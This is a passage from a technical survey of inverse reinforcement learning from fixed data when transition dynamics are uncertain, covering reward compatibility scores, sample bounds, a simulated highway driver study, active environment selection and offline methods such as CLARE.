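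Theorem 6.3 of *Reward Compatibility* gives the number of trajectories sufficient to bring both estimates within ε of the true scores with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds below omit constants and smaller logarithmic factors. As before, Z is the number of covered combinations and ρ is the probability of the rarest one.

| Rewards to score | Expert trajectories | Behavioural trajectories |
|---|---|---|
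| One | $\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^5}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}\ln^2\frac{Z}{\delta}$ |
| All at once | $\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{H^4}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{Z}{\delta}\left(S+\ln\frac{Z}{\delta}\right)$ |

Both behavioural bounds also include the number of trajectories it takes to see every covered combination at least once.

For a single reward, the expert's return is estimated by averaging independent totals, so the number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Guaranteeing accuracy for every possible reward takes HSA times as many, which is 400 times as many with H = 10 stages, S = 20 states and A = 2 actions. An observer who chooses ten candidates before looking at the data doesn't need that many. They can apply the one-reward guarantee to each candidate with a tenth of the error probability, which adds only a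 logarithmic factor. The stronger guarantee matters when a program uses the data to search for a reward, because such a search tends to find rewards whose estimated scores happen to be too low.

The one-reward bound grows with the fifth power of H partly because, for the sake of the proof, the algorithm splits the behavioural data into H parts and uses a different part for each stage. In small environments this wastes data. If the hidden constants are similar, then with 10 stages, 200 covered combinations and δ = 0.05, the bound for all rewards is lower than the one-reward bound unless there are more than about 75 states.

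### Experts with a known shortfall

Sometimes the observer knows that the expert is not optimal and that its shortfall from optimal performance under the true reward lies between L and U. Lazzati and colleagues define a candidate reward's noncompatibility as the distance from the expert's shortfall under that reward to the interval [L, U]. The score is zero if the shortfall is inside the interval.

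Write Δ_m and Δ_M for the lowest and highest shortfall over the consistent set. Proposition 6.2 gives the two extreme scores:

$$\overline{C}^{\,w} = \max\{L-\Delta_m,\ \Delta_M-U,\ 0\}, \qquad \overline{C}^{\,b} = \max\{L-\Delta_M,\ \Delta_m-U,\ 0\}$$

The worst score is the furthest that the range of possible shortfalls extends beyond [L, U] on either side. The best score is the gap between that range and [L, U], or zero if they overlap. CATY-OFF-IRL has already computed both shortfalls, so it needs no new passes to calculate these scores, and the sample bounds stay the same.

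With a2 untried and an allowed shortfall of up to 0.2, the reward with c = 0.2 scores between 0 and 0.6. The table gives the same calculation for other values of c.

| c | Best achievable return | Score, optimal expert | Score, shortfall of up to 0.2 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

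When the lower bound L is above zero, the constant reward scores L, because the expert's shortfall under it is zero in every model. An observer who knows that the expert's mistakes reduce its return can therefore exclude the constant reward, which is impossible when the expert is optimal.

Trustworthy values for L and U are hard to find. They must be in the units of the reward, so knowing that a driver wastes at most five minutes a day helps only if the candidate rewards are also in minutes. A loose bound may not narrow down the reward at all. In the discounted setting of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), an expert whose bound is 1/(1 − γ) or more places no constraint on the reward.

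*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which combines declared bounds from several imperfect demonstrators, fixes the scale by requiring nonnegative rewards that sum to one over all state-action pairs. On this scale, a bound that looks strict can be loose. The paper's grid-world experiment has 2,000 state-action pairs, so the average reward is 0.0005, yet each demonstrator may fall short of the optimal return by up to 0.1. Returns are weighted averages of the rewards, so any reward that gives no state-action pair more than 0.1 meets the bound, whatever the demonstrators do. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance. This is reasonable for training an agent, but it makes the bound a tuning parameter, so a low score relative to it is no longer evidence that the reward fits the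 expert.

### Choosing a threshold

An observer who will accept any reward with a score of at most Δ has to allow for errors in the estimated scores. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the estimates are within 0.02 of the true scores. Accepting only rewards with estimates of at most 0.08 prevents wrong acceptances, but also rejects some rewards whose true scores are between 0.06 and 0.1. Accepting estimates up to 0.12 prevents wrong rejections, but lets in some rewards whose true scores are between 0.1 and 0.14. To be sure of both acceptances and rejections, the observer can certify a reward if its estimated worst score is at most 0.08 and exclude it if its estimated best score is above 0.12.

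This method cannot certify exact compatibility. With Δ = 0, an observer could avoid every wrong acceptance only by requiring an estimated score below −0.02, which almost no compatible reward would meet. An observer who needs exact compatibility can use PIRLO instead.

Raising the threshold doesn't make up for missing data either. With a2 untried, the undecided rewards are those with c from 0 up to 1. Setting Δ to 0.2 certifies rewards with c of at least 0.8 and excludes those with c below −0.2, so the undecided range moves down by 0.2 but stays the same width.

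A positive threshold softens the "bitter lesson" that an observer who has only the expert's recordings cannot certify a reward that trades a loss now for a gain later. With Δ = 0.1, the observer can accept a reward under which the driver pays a toll of 0.1, provided the toll road then leads to the best possible state. As Lazzati and colleagues point out, a larger threshold allows a wider variety of rewards but also larger errors.

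### Scores below zero

No policy earns more than the best one, so the true noncompatibility is never negative. The estimate can be negative because CATY-OFF-IRL takes the expert's return from one dataset and the optimal return from the other. A slightly negative estimate is usually sampling noise, but a strongly negative one suggests that the behavioural data lack the expert's own transitions.

Suppose a1 gives no reward and always leads to s2, which is worth 1. The second policy always plays a2, which gives no reward and leads to s1, worth 0. The expert's trajectories have a return of 1. The behavioural data contain no trials of a1, so a1 leads to s1 in the worst-case model and the lowest optimal return is 0. The estimated best score is 0 − 1 = −1.

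*Reward Compatibility* allows this. In Remark 6.1, Lazzati and colleagues choose not to use the expert's trajectories to estimate the transition model, though they note that doing so might help in practice. They then present it as an advantage that Theorem 6.3 does not require the second policy to cover the expert's actions. But the proof fixes the expert's return at its true value while the optimal return varies across models. Their definition of the best score takes both returns from the same model. Under that definition, the best score here would be 0, because an expert whose a1 led to s1 would also earn nothing. The two versions agree when the behavioural data cover the expert's transitions.

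For an optimal expert, a best score of −1 is a correct but useless lower bound. In the formula for imperfect experts, the same value can make the worst score too high. With L = 0 and U = 0.2, a lowest shortfall of −1 gives a worst score of 1, although the expert is optimal in every model that fits both datasets.

As with IRLO, pooling the two datasets fixes this. In the example, the expert's trajectories then show that a1 leads to s2, so the lowest optimal return rises to 1 and both scores become 0. The observer can set any remaining small negative shortfall to zero before applying Proposition 6.2.

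### Large state spaces

Learning the feasible set requires knowing what the expert does in almost every state. Lazzati and colleagues show this with an environment that has one stage, two actions and S possible starting states. The observer knows that a1 gives the same reward θ in every state and a2 gives a reward of 0. If the expert always plays a1, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert plays a2 in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 and the others require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 is feasible. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to check all S states, even if it can query the expert in any state it chooses.

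This example is a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear combinations of d known features. This structure makes ordinary reinforcement learning efficient in very large state spaces, because the agent can learn about all states from a few. It doesn't help here because it doesn't restrict the expert's choices. Lazzati and colleagues prove that an observer who already knows the expert's policy can learn the feasible set from a number of episodes that doesn't depend on S. Requiring similar states to have similar features doesn't help either, since the expert may still choose differently in neighbouring states.

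The exceptional state barely affects the score. If all starting states are equally likely, an expert who plays a2 in one of them loses θ/S, which is at most one millionth with a million states. An observer who misses that state makes an error of the same size. In a linear environment, CATY-IRL, the version of the algorithm for an observer who can explore the environment, therefore needs about H³d/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵d²/ε² exploration episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. Without this linear structure, the number of episodes depends on the number of states. Any algorithm that scores all rewards accurately then needs at least about H³S²A/ε² exploration episodes, and CATY-IRL comes close to that minimum.

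Lazzati and colleagues give guarantees for fixed data only in environments small enough to list every state. Their best and worst scores treat each combination of state, action and stage as either covered by the data or completely unconstrained. If the second policy spreads its visits over a million states, the rarest combination has a probability of at most one millionth, and the bound on behavioural trajectories grows accordingly. In a continuous space, nearly every action would count as untried. That would be far too cautious in a linear environment, where trials in one state are informative about others with similar features. A better definition would measure coverage by features instead of individual states, but Lazzati and colleagues leave this to future work. They report no experiments with either algorithm.

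*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* runs on large problems with fixed data by training neural networks for the reward and the state values. It penalises violations of the optimality conditions only for actions that occur in the data. When a2 is missing from the data, those conditions would not exclude a reward with c = −0.3, although the expert falls short of optimal by at least 0.3 under that reward in every model consistent with the data.

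## Reading a wide gap and choosing what data to collect

If most rewards stay undecided, the observer needs to know why and whether more data would help. Lazzati and colleagues faced this problem when they applied PIRLO, their cautious compatibility test, to recordings of human drivers.

### Ten drivers on a simulated highway

Ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway, trying to keep the trip safe and short. Each trajectory has 400 stages, and at each stage the driver turns left, turns right or continues forward. Each moment in the recordings has 25 features. Lazzati and colleagues reduced these to five, which give 80 states: whether the left lane, the right lane and the road ahead are free, whether the car is changing lanes, and which of five speed bands it is in. They pooled all ten drivers' trajectories as behavioural data, took each driver in turn as the expert, and tested three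 hand-made rewards.

The copying reward assigns reward to whatever the driver did. The driving reward penalises an occupied right lane, a car ahead and changing lanes, which roughly matches the findings of an earlier analysis of the same drivers. The third reward is the negative of the driving reward.

| Reward | Drivers for whom it passes the lenient test | Drivers for whom it passes the strict test |
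|---|---|---|
| Copying reward | 10 | 10 |
| Driving reward | 6 | 0 |
| Negative of the driving reward | 0 | 0 |

The driving reward is therefore undecided for six drivers and excluded for four. Those four drivers all belong to two of the clusters from the earlier analysis, so the exclusions may reflect real differences in driving style. The lenient test can exclude a reward, as it did the third one, though a reward for sitting behind other cars and changing lanes is easy to exclude.

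We learn little about the drivers from the copying reward's perfect record. If it assigns 1 to each of the driver's recorded actions and 0 to anything else, the driver receives the maximum at every stage and no alternative can do better in any model, as long as the recorded actions lead only to states in the driver's own recordings.

Even this result depended on removing data. Other drivers in the pool sometimes took the same action in the same coarse state and ended up somewhere the tested driver had never been. The copying reward is zero there, so the worst case for the driver's action fell below the best case for an alternative. Lazzati and colleagues removed these transitions from the behavioural data and report that the copying reward would otherwise have failed the strict test. But because the transitions did happen, a model estimated without them makes the outcomes of the driver's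 actions look more predictable than they were, and the stated confidence level no longer applies.

The coarse states are another problem. "Car ahead" covers both a car just in front and one much further off, so the next state depends on details that the 80 states leave out. A driver who turns in one case and continues forward in the other seems to act at random. PIRLO stores only one action for each state and stage, so an exclusion may depend on which action the program happened to store. Lazzati and colleagues say that the reduction made the drivers' policies look more random, and that their driving reward is not exactly the one from the earlier analysis. The experiment is a useful demonstration of the method, but it is weak evidence about what these drivers wanted.

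Much of the gap probably comes from counting transitions separately at each stage. A trajectory contributes only one transition per stage, which can fall in any of up to 240 combinations of state and action. Suppose the data cover 10,000 combinations of state, action and stage, with at most 40 states occurring at any one stage. At an error probability of 0.05, PIRLO's L1 ball then excludes no model until the same combination has occurred about 40 times.

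If an observer assumes that traffic behaves the same way throughout the trip, they can add up the counts from all stages without making new recordings. A state and action that occur five times per stage then have about 2,000 trials, and the radius of the ball falls from over 2, where it excludes nothing, to about 0.6. The bounds remain valid if the assumption holds, but they will still be wider than necessary if the backward pass chooses the probabilities separately at each stage.

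### Why the expert's data alone certify so little

More samples don't help with actions that nobody tried. The "bitter lesson" about having only the expert's recordings is Lazzati and colleagues' Proposition 8.1, which shows that a reward function can be certified only if, in every state the expert visits, the expert's action has at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative.

The proof compares the expert's action a^E with an alternative a in a visited state s. For the expert to be optimal under a consistent model p′, the reward must satisfy

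$$r_h(s,a) \le r_h(s,a^E) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a^E)\,V_{h+1}(s') - \sum_{s'} p'_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')$$

where V is the optimal value under p′. The data say where a^E leads but not where a leads. One consistent model therefore sends a straight to the most valuable next state, which doesn't affect any values at stage h + 1. The last sum is then the highest next-state value, while the sum before it is only an average of next-state values. Their difference is zero or negative, so r_h(s, a) can be at most r_h(s, a^E).

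Suppose we change the two-stage example so that s1 is worth 1 and s2 is worth 0. The expert still plays a1, which leads to s1. If nobody has tried a2, it might also lead to s1, so the reward for a1 must be at least the reward for a2. The observer cannot certify that the expert accepted a lower immediate reward to reach s1, even if that is what happened.

The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. With the original values, where s1 is worth 0 and s2 is worth 1, the reward for a1 must be at least 1 higher than the reward for a2, because a2 might lead to the better state.

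Under any certifiable reward, an agent that always took the action with the highest immediate reward could reproduce the expert's choices if it broke ties the right way. Planning therefore adds nothing on the expert's path, and inferring a reward comes close to imitating the expert. Accepting rewards with noncompatibility scores up to a small positive threshold loosens this limit only by the size of the threshold.

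By Proposition 8.2, the remedy is to collect data on an alternative action whose transitions differ from those of the expert's action. The proof constructs a certifiable reward that gives the alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action, by assigning higher values to the states that the expert's action is more likely to reach. In the changed example, if the observer learns that a2 always leads to s2, then a1 is worth its immediate reward plus 1, a2 is worth only its immediate reward, and r(a1) can be as low as r(a2) − 1.

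How much reward the expert could have given up depends on how different the two actions are. If a2 leads to s2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to s1, r(a1) can be no lower than r(a2) − 0.4. If the observer estimates this probability from 40 successes in 100 trials, the L1 ball includes probabilities as low as about 0.16, and the limit rises to r(a2) − 0.16. The observer therefore learns little about what the expert was willing to give up from trials of an action that does almost the same thing as the expert's.

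### Finding the missing trials

When a strict test fails, it fails at a particular state and stage, for a particular rejected action. The observer can find out what data would help by checking where the best-case and worst-case models differ about what follows that action.

In the three-stage example, a2 leads to s2 with a known probability of 0.4. In s2, one option reaches the destination half the time and nobody has tried the other. Rewards with c from 0.2 up to 0.4 are undecided only because of the untried option, so further trials of a2 would not help decide them. If many trials show that the untried option works 70 per cent of the time, a2 is worth 0.28 in both models, and the gap closes. If the option works less than half the time, a2 is worth 0.2. An observer who only wants to test a reward with c = 0.5 needs none of these trials, because that reward is already certified.

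Varied behavioural data are the most direct remedy for a wide gap because they reduce the uncertainty about transitions without further assumptions about the expert's competence. However, this approach requires more trajectories. When the expert's recordings are the only data, Lazzati and colleagues' bound on the number of trajectories does not depend on the number of actions, since there is only one action to learn about in each visited state. The bounds on the reward are then easier to estimate, but they are the uninformative ones of Proposition 8.1.

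Pooling demonstrations from several experts may add less variety than it seems to. Ten competent drivers will all avoid turning into an occupied lane, so their combined trips contain few examples of what happens after such a turn. A test driver can try the turn in a simulator but not on a real road. Where trials are too dangerous, knowledge of the outcome has to come from another source.

Lazzati and colleagues suggest ignoring rarely visited combinations to save data, but this widens the gap. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a combination that occurs once in a million trajectories, an observer needs about three million trajectories, while a cut-off at one in a thousand requires about three thousand. But once the observer treats a rejected action on the expert's path as unseen, the argument behind Proposition 8.1 applies to that action again. In the changed example, discarding the trials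 of a2 would raise the lowest certifiable r(a1) from r(a2) − 1 back to r(a2). The cut-off must also be low enough to keep the expert's own actions.

### Choosing the environment in which the expert acts

Many rewards can fit an expert's demonstrations, even when the observer knows every transition probability. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this ambiguity by letting the observer choose which environments to watch the expert in. The environments share one reward but have different, known dynamics. The expert chooses actions at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the actions' values.

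The two-stage example shows why the choice matters. With the level of randomness used in the experiments, an expert whose a1 beats a2 by c − q plays a1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(c-q)}}$$

If q equals c, the expert plays each action half the time, and a small change in c would noticeably change the frequencies. If q is 0.5 below c, the expert plays a2 only about once in 22,000 trips, so almost every trip looks the same and the observer learns only that c is well above q. The observer would learn the most about c from trips where q is near c, but can't pick those trips reliably without knowing c.

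The algorithm therefore starts by cycling through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that matter for transfer and are still uncertain after earlier demonstrations. With n rounds of m trajectories each, the loss from using the learnt reward in the worst of the available environments falls in proportion to 1/(nm), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects the length of the initial phase but not this rate. An environment outside the available set may add a further loss that no amount of data from the set can remove, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any of the observed environments.

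In one experiment, an agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze, and the observer could choose among 100 mazes. Active selection without the initial phase did as well with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. The expert wanders at random in these mazes, so the observer can infer that all the reachable states have the same reward.

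The benefit of active selection depends on how much the environments differ. In a second experiment with ten randomly generated environments, the observer learnt a reward from 100 trajectories, and the researchers tested it in 1,000 new environments. When the original ten differed unevenly, the worst-case loss was 0.126 with active selection and 0.196 with cycling. When they were all about equally different, the losses were 0.029 and 0.032. When every environment revealed the same information, active selection made no difference.

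The theory only partly explains these gains. The proven rate for active selection is better than the rate for cycling if there are more environments than identifiable reward parameters, but the second experiment has ten environments and up to 100 parameters. The best-performing version also skips the initial phase that the guarantee requires.

None of this reduces uncertainty about transitions, because the method takes the dynamics as known. It also assumes that the reward is a linear combination of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert is. If the observer is wrong about the randomness, this adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. The framework does not cover experts who always take the best action. In the two-stage example, though, an observer could still locate such an expert's c by repeatedly setting q to the middle of the remaining range, which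 halves the range each time.

### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Watching several people in the same environment can also shrink the set of rewards, even if none of them is optimal. Suppose the first driver is optimal and plays a1, so c is at least q. A second driver with the same goals loses at most 0.1 by playing a2, so c is at most q + 0.1. If q is 0.3, c is between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas the first driver's choice alone sets no upper limit. The second driver's trips also provide the missing trials of a2.

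*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* turns each declared limit on a demonstrator's loss into a constraint and keeps the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink this set if its declared limit is below α/Z, where Z is now the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on pairs that none of them visited.

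A single reward proves this. It is spread evenly over the Z visited pairs and is zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators earn the maximum, 1/Z, so this reward is in their joint set. The new demonstrator spends a fraction α of the time on new pairs and earns only (1 − α)/Z. If the shortfall of α/Z exceeds the declared limit, the new demonstrator's data rules this reward out. With 1,000 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.0002.

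Two further theorems bound how far the optimal policy can fall short under any reward left in the set. One gives a small bound if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their declared limits are small. The other allows every demonstrator to be poor, but each seriously wrong reward must violate some demonstrator's constraint. This requires the declared limits to be close to the actual losses.

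The main experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knows only one portal. The method selects the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse policy, and the score is how far the truly optimal policy falls short under that reward. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that fits one reward to all the data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators did often, and at most one of them used any given portal. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy.

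These improvements are large, but they apply to one selected reward and do not measure the width of the set. The declared limit of 0.1 is also far too loose to meet the condition that guarantees shrinkage.

A second experiment fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required up to five different tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool. The learnt model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

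The theorems assume the transition model is known. An observer who has to estimate it can still benefit from demonstrators who make different mistakes, because they try different actions. But the observer then needs reliable bounds on the demonstrators' losses and enough trials of the actions they took.

### Using the expert's competence to constrain the transitions

An expert's choices also reveal something about the environment if the observer already knows what the expert wants. If c is known to be 0.4 and an optimal driver chooses a1, then q is at most 0.4, even though nobody has tried the side street. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for settings such as intensive care, where doctors can often say which outcomes are good but not how a patient will respond to an untried treatment.

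The method divides the actions in each visited state into those the expert took and those it avoided. A transition model is acceptable only if the actions taken have values within ε of each other and each is worth at least ε more than any avoided action. The second requirement is stricter than near-optimality. With c = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, it limits q to 0.3, which would rule out the true value if q were 0.35.

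One version of the method solves a series of quadratic programs to find a single model that satisfies the constraints and stays close to the observed frequencies. The Bayesian version samples many such models from a posterior. Sampling without regard to the constraints would mean discarding nearly all the samples, so the sampler bounces off the constraint boundaries and rejects 20 to 60 per cent of its samples.

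Benac and colleagues tested both versions on a 25-state grid and ten random 15-state environments. For each learnt model, they computed the best policy, then measured the share of states where its action was truly near-optimal. They repeated this with a reward the experts had not been pursuing.

| Method | Grid | Grid, new reward | Random | Random, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed observed frequencies | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
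| Single constrained model | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Constrained posterior | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The gains under the original reward are large, partly because the constraints force the model to favour the expert's actions. For the same reason, on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the constrained model favoured in every state an action that the clinicians had used there, compared with 52 per cent of states for the frequencies. The new reward is a better test of whether the method has learnt about the environment, and the results under it are mixed. In the random environments, the constrained posterior did worse than the frequencies. The single model's total error in the transition probabilities was only about 3 per cent lower than that of the frequencies on the grid and 8 per cent lower in the random environments.

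An observer testing a reward cannot use that reward to constrain the transitions. Suppose a2 is untried and the observer wants to test c = 0.4. If the observer keeps only the models in which an expert with c = 0.4 would play a1, that removes every q above 0.4, and the reward then passes the strict test in all the remaining models. The same would happen for any c from 0 to 1, so every undecided reward would pass.

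Evidence from another expert avoids this circularity. Suppose a courier also stays on the ring road, and the courier's pay is public and gives c = 0.4. If the courier knows the side street and chooses well, q is at most 0.4. The observer can then certify any reward for the original driver with c of at least 0.4, instead of only those with c of at least 1.

Constraints of this kind don't fit easily into extended value iteration. The value of an action depends on transitions at later steps, so a limit on that value links the probabilities in different states, and the set of acceptable models is no longer rectangular. Benac and colleagues also show that the set can be non-convex, meaning a mixture of two acceptable models may be unacceptable. A backward pass that treats the probabilities in each state as independent of the others loses some of the information in the expert's choices.

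Benac and colleagues also tried learning the reward and the transitions together. On the grid, the resulting policy earned 115.4, almost the same as the 115.7 earned with the true reward. But the procedure's initial guess already had the correct reward of 10 at the goal, with 0 everywhere else. It had to learn only the penalties along the way, which is much easier than inferring an unknown goal.

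## Learning a single reward when the dynamics are uncertain

Training a new agent requires a single reward, and bounds on a set of rewards do not supply one. Four methods learn such a reward from fixed data while allowing for errors in the transition model. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) starts from the formula for feasible rewards and lowers each entry where data are thin. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward network to favour recorded behaviour over simulated behaviour. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) searches for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, assuming an agent that avoids transitions it cannot predict. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) infers the expert's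 beliefs about the dynamics along with the reward.

| Method | Main assumption | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The data cover the policy used to compare rewards | Planning with the lowered reward is nearly optimal for its target |
| Yue and colleagues | The ensemble's uncertainty tracks its errors | A bound on how far the learnt policy falls short of the expert |
| Zeng and colleagues | The expert randomises, and the data cover the actions the expert takes | For linear rewards, a policy close to the expert's |
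| Wei and colleagues | The expert's beliefs are accurate where there are data | A bound on the difference between the learnt policy's return and the expert's |

### Lowering the reward entry by entry

The formula for feasible rewards combines a value V for each state, a penalty A for each rejected action and the transition probabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' method the observer chooses V and A, uses the observed frequencies as probabilities, and subtracts an amount b that covers the likely error:

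$$\hat r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a) - b_h(s,a)$$

The target is the reward that the same V and A give with the true probabilities. With high probability, no entry of the estimate exceeds the target. In the two-stage example, let V be 0.4 in s0, 0 in s1 and 1 in s2, let A be 0.1 for a2, and let the true q be 0.3. The target for a2 is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0. If a2 has led to s2 in 25 per cent of trials, the formula without b gives 0.05, so b must be at least 0.05.

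Reward entries that are too low do less harm in planning than entries that are too high. Suppose the agent plans in the true environment and the lowered reward reduces the expert's return by at most ε. Under the lowered reward, the best policy's return is at least the expert's, and so at least the expert's target return minus ε. The policy's return under the target reward is no lower, because no entry of the target is lower. It therefore falls short of the optimum by at most ε.

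When the only data are complete expert trajectories, the number of trajectories needed grows at most as H³S²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. Zhao and colleagues report no experiments.

The amount b accounts for sampling error but not ambiguity, since the observer still has to choose V and A. Setting both to zero gives a target of zero everywhere, which fits any expert. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that the penalties also make the set of estimated rewards non-convex, so a good one is hard to find. They describe the set with linear constraints instead. A linear program can then find the reward under which the expert most outperforms, for example, a policy that acts at random.

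The expert is guaranteed to be exactly optimal under PIRLO's certified rewards, but not under a lowered reward, because b can be larger for the expert's action than for an alternative.

Even the entry-by-entry minimum of several compatible rewards can be incompatible. Suppose a1 leads to s1, and a2 leads to s2, where the reward is always 0. One reward function gives 1 for a1, 0 in s1 and 1 for a2. Another gives 0 for a1, 1 in s1 and 1 for a2. Both routes have a total reward of 1 under either function, so the expert's choice of a1 is optimal. The minimum of the two functions is 0 along the expert's route but still 1 for a2, so a1 is no longer optimal.

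*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a similar failure in choosing a response from a pool of candidates. In one example, the minimum of the rewards that fit the data is 0 for both responses, so it does not help pick out a good one. In another example, the minimum works well.

### Learning a reward in a simulated environment

CLARE trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict transitions, then alternates between two steps. First, it raises the reward on recorded actions and lowers it on actions the current policy takes in simulation. Then it improves the policy in simulation under the new reward. An agent trained this way tends to stay in regions covered by the data.

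CLARE also weights each recorded action by how well the ensemble predicts its outcome. Where the ensemble is too uncertain, the weight cancels the reward increase that an expert's action would otherwise receive. This is sensible for training an agent that must rely on the ensemble, but the resulting low reward is not evidence that the expert disliked the action.

The bound on the learnt policy's loss multiplies the transition model's average error by 2γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.99, this factor is 198, so an average error of 0.01, measured as half the L1 distance, adds 1.98 to the bound. On the theorem's scale, any two returns differ by at most 2.

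In experiments, Yue and colleagues used 10,000 recorded transitions from simulated running robots, and CLARE had the highest score among six methods in 11 of 12 tests. With half expert and half random data on the Walker2d robot, it scored 2,874, and the next best method scored 257. When they trained an agent in the original simulator, its performance was more stable with the learnt reward than with the true reward.

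Zeng and colleagues got very different results for CLARE. On the HalfCheetah robot, with transition data from medium and expert policies, CLARE scored 623, while their own method scored 11,231 and the expert 12,175. They attribute the low score to CLARE imitating the mixture of all the data, which works badly when expert data are a small share. In the original tests of CLARE, at least half the data came from the expert. Zeng and colleagues' method scored highest in six of nine settings, including all those with HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

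The method fits the transition model first and then searches for a reward. For each candidate, it finds the best policy in the learnt model, penalising actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. It selects the reward whose policy makes the recorded expert actions most likely.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition data need to cover only the actions that the expert takes. Their theorem concerns how well a reward reproduces the expert's actions in the learnt model. Whatever that model predicts for a2, some value of c will reproduce the expert's choice of a1. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier result that an observer without data on the alternatives can certify very few rewards.

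### How a cautious model changes the inferred reward

A penalty on uncertain actions can distort the reward that the observer infers. Suppose an expert randomises as in the earlier example, playing a1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(c − q))). With c = 0.41 and q = 0.3, this expert plays a1 90 per cent of the time. If the observer's model has the right q but subtracts 0.2 from a2 for uncertainty, a2 is worth 0.1 in the model, and the observer infers c = 0.21 from the same behaviour. An agent with that reward and no penalty would play a1 14 per cent of the time in the real environment.

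Zeng and colleagues tested their learnt reward by using it to label a second dataset and training an agent on the labels. The agent did about as well as one trained directly on that dataset. But the training algorithm again penalised uncertain actions, so the test could not reveal this kind of distortion.

The same issue is easier to see in Wei and colleagues' method. It maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, plus λ times the likelihood of the observed transitions under the expert's supposed beliefs. The weight λ represents how accurate the observer thinks those beliefs are. When λ is large, the objective is approximately

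$$\max_{r}\ \max_{p'}\ \big[\,J(\pi^E; r, p) - J^*(r; p')\,\big]$$

where p is the true model, p′ has to fit the data, and J* includes a bonus for randomising. The method therefore chooses the model in which an optimal agent would earn least. Apart from the bonus, maximising this expression is the same as minimising the best noncompatibility score from the earlier section. The method thus favours rewards that pass the lenient test. To look for rewards that pass the strict test, the observer would have to choose the p′ in which an optimal agent earns most.

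The pessimistic choice makes sense for training a robust agent. In tests on the same three robots, with ten expert trajectories, Wei and colleagues' algorithms beat the other methods in six of nine settings and did clearly worse in one. They took the other methods' scores from Zeng and colleagues. Their algorithms needed no hand-designed penalty, though the version that fits beliefs without the large-λ simplification was less stable in training.

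Ni and colleagues relate both techniques to robust planning. In their account, an adversarially chosen model corresponds to robust planning with an explicit set of models, and an uncertainty penalty corresponds to a softer version of the same problem. Their method uses no explicit conservatism, which challenges the idea that learning from fixed data requires it.

The inferred reward still depends on the model when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that cannot see the full state and estimates it with an imperfect model. Errors in those estimates add a separate term to the reward error, which more comparisons do not reduce because they reduce only the sampling error.

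### Experts with mistaken beliefs

The compatibility tests assume that the expert knows the true dynamics. Suppose a driver's true reward has c = 0.2, and the driver believes that q is 0.1 when it is 0.3. Staying on the ring road is optimal in the driver's model, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. An observer with unlimited data knows that q is 0.3 and excludes every reward with c below 0.3, including the true one. More data on the side street only make the observer more confident, because they contain no information about the driver's beliefs.

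*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) demonstrated this problem with users whose internal model of the dynamics was wrong. A standard method learnt the wrong rewards when it assumed that the users knew the real dynamics, but learnt accurate rewards when the researchers gave it their estimate of the users' internal model.

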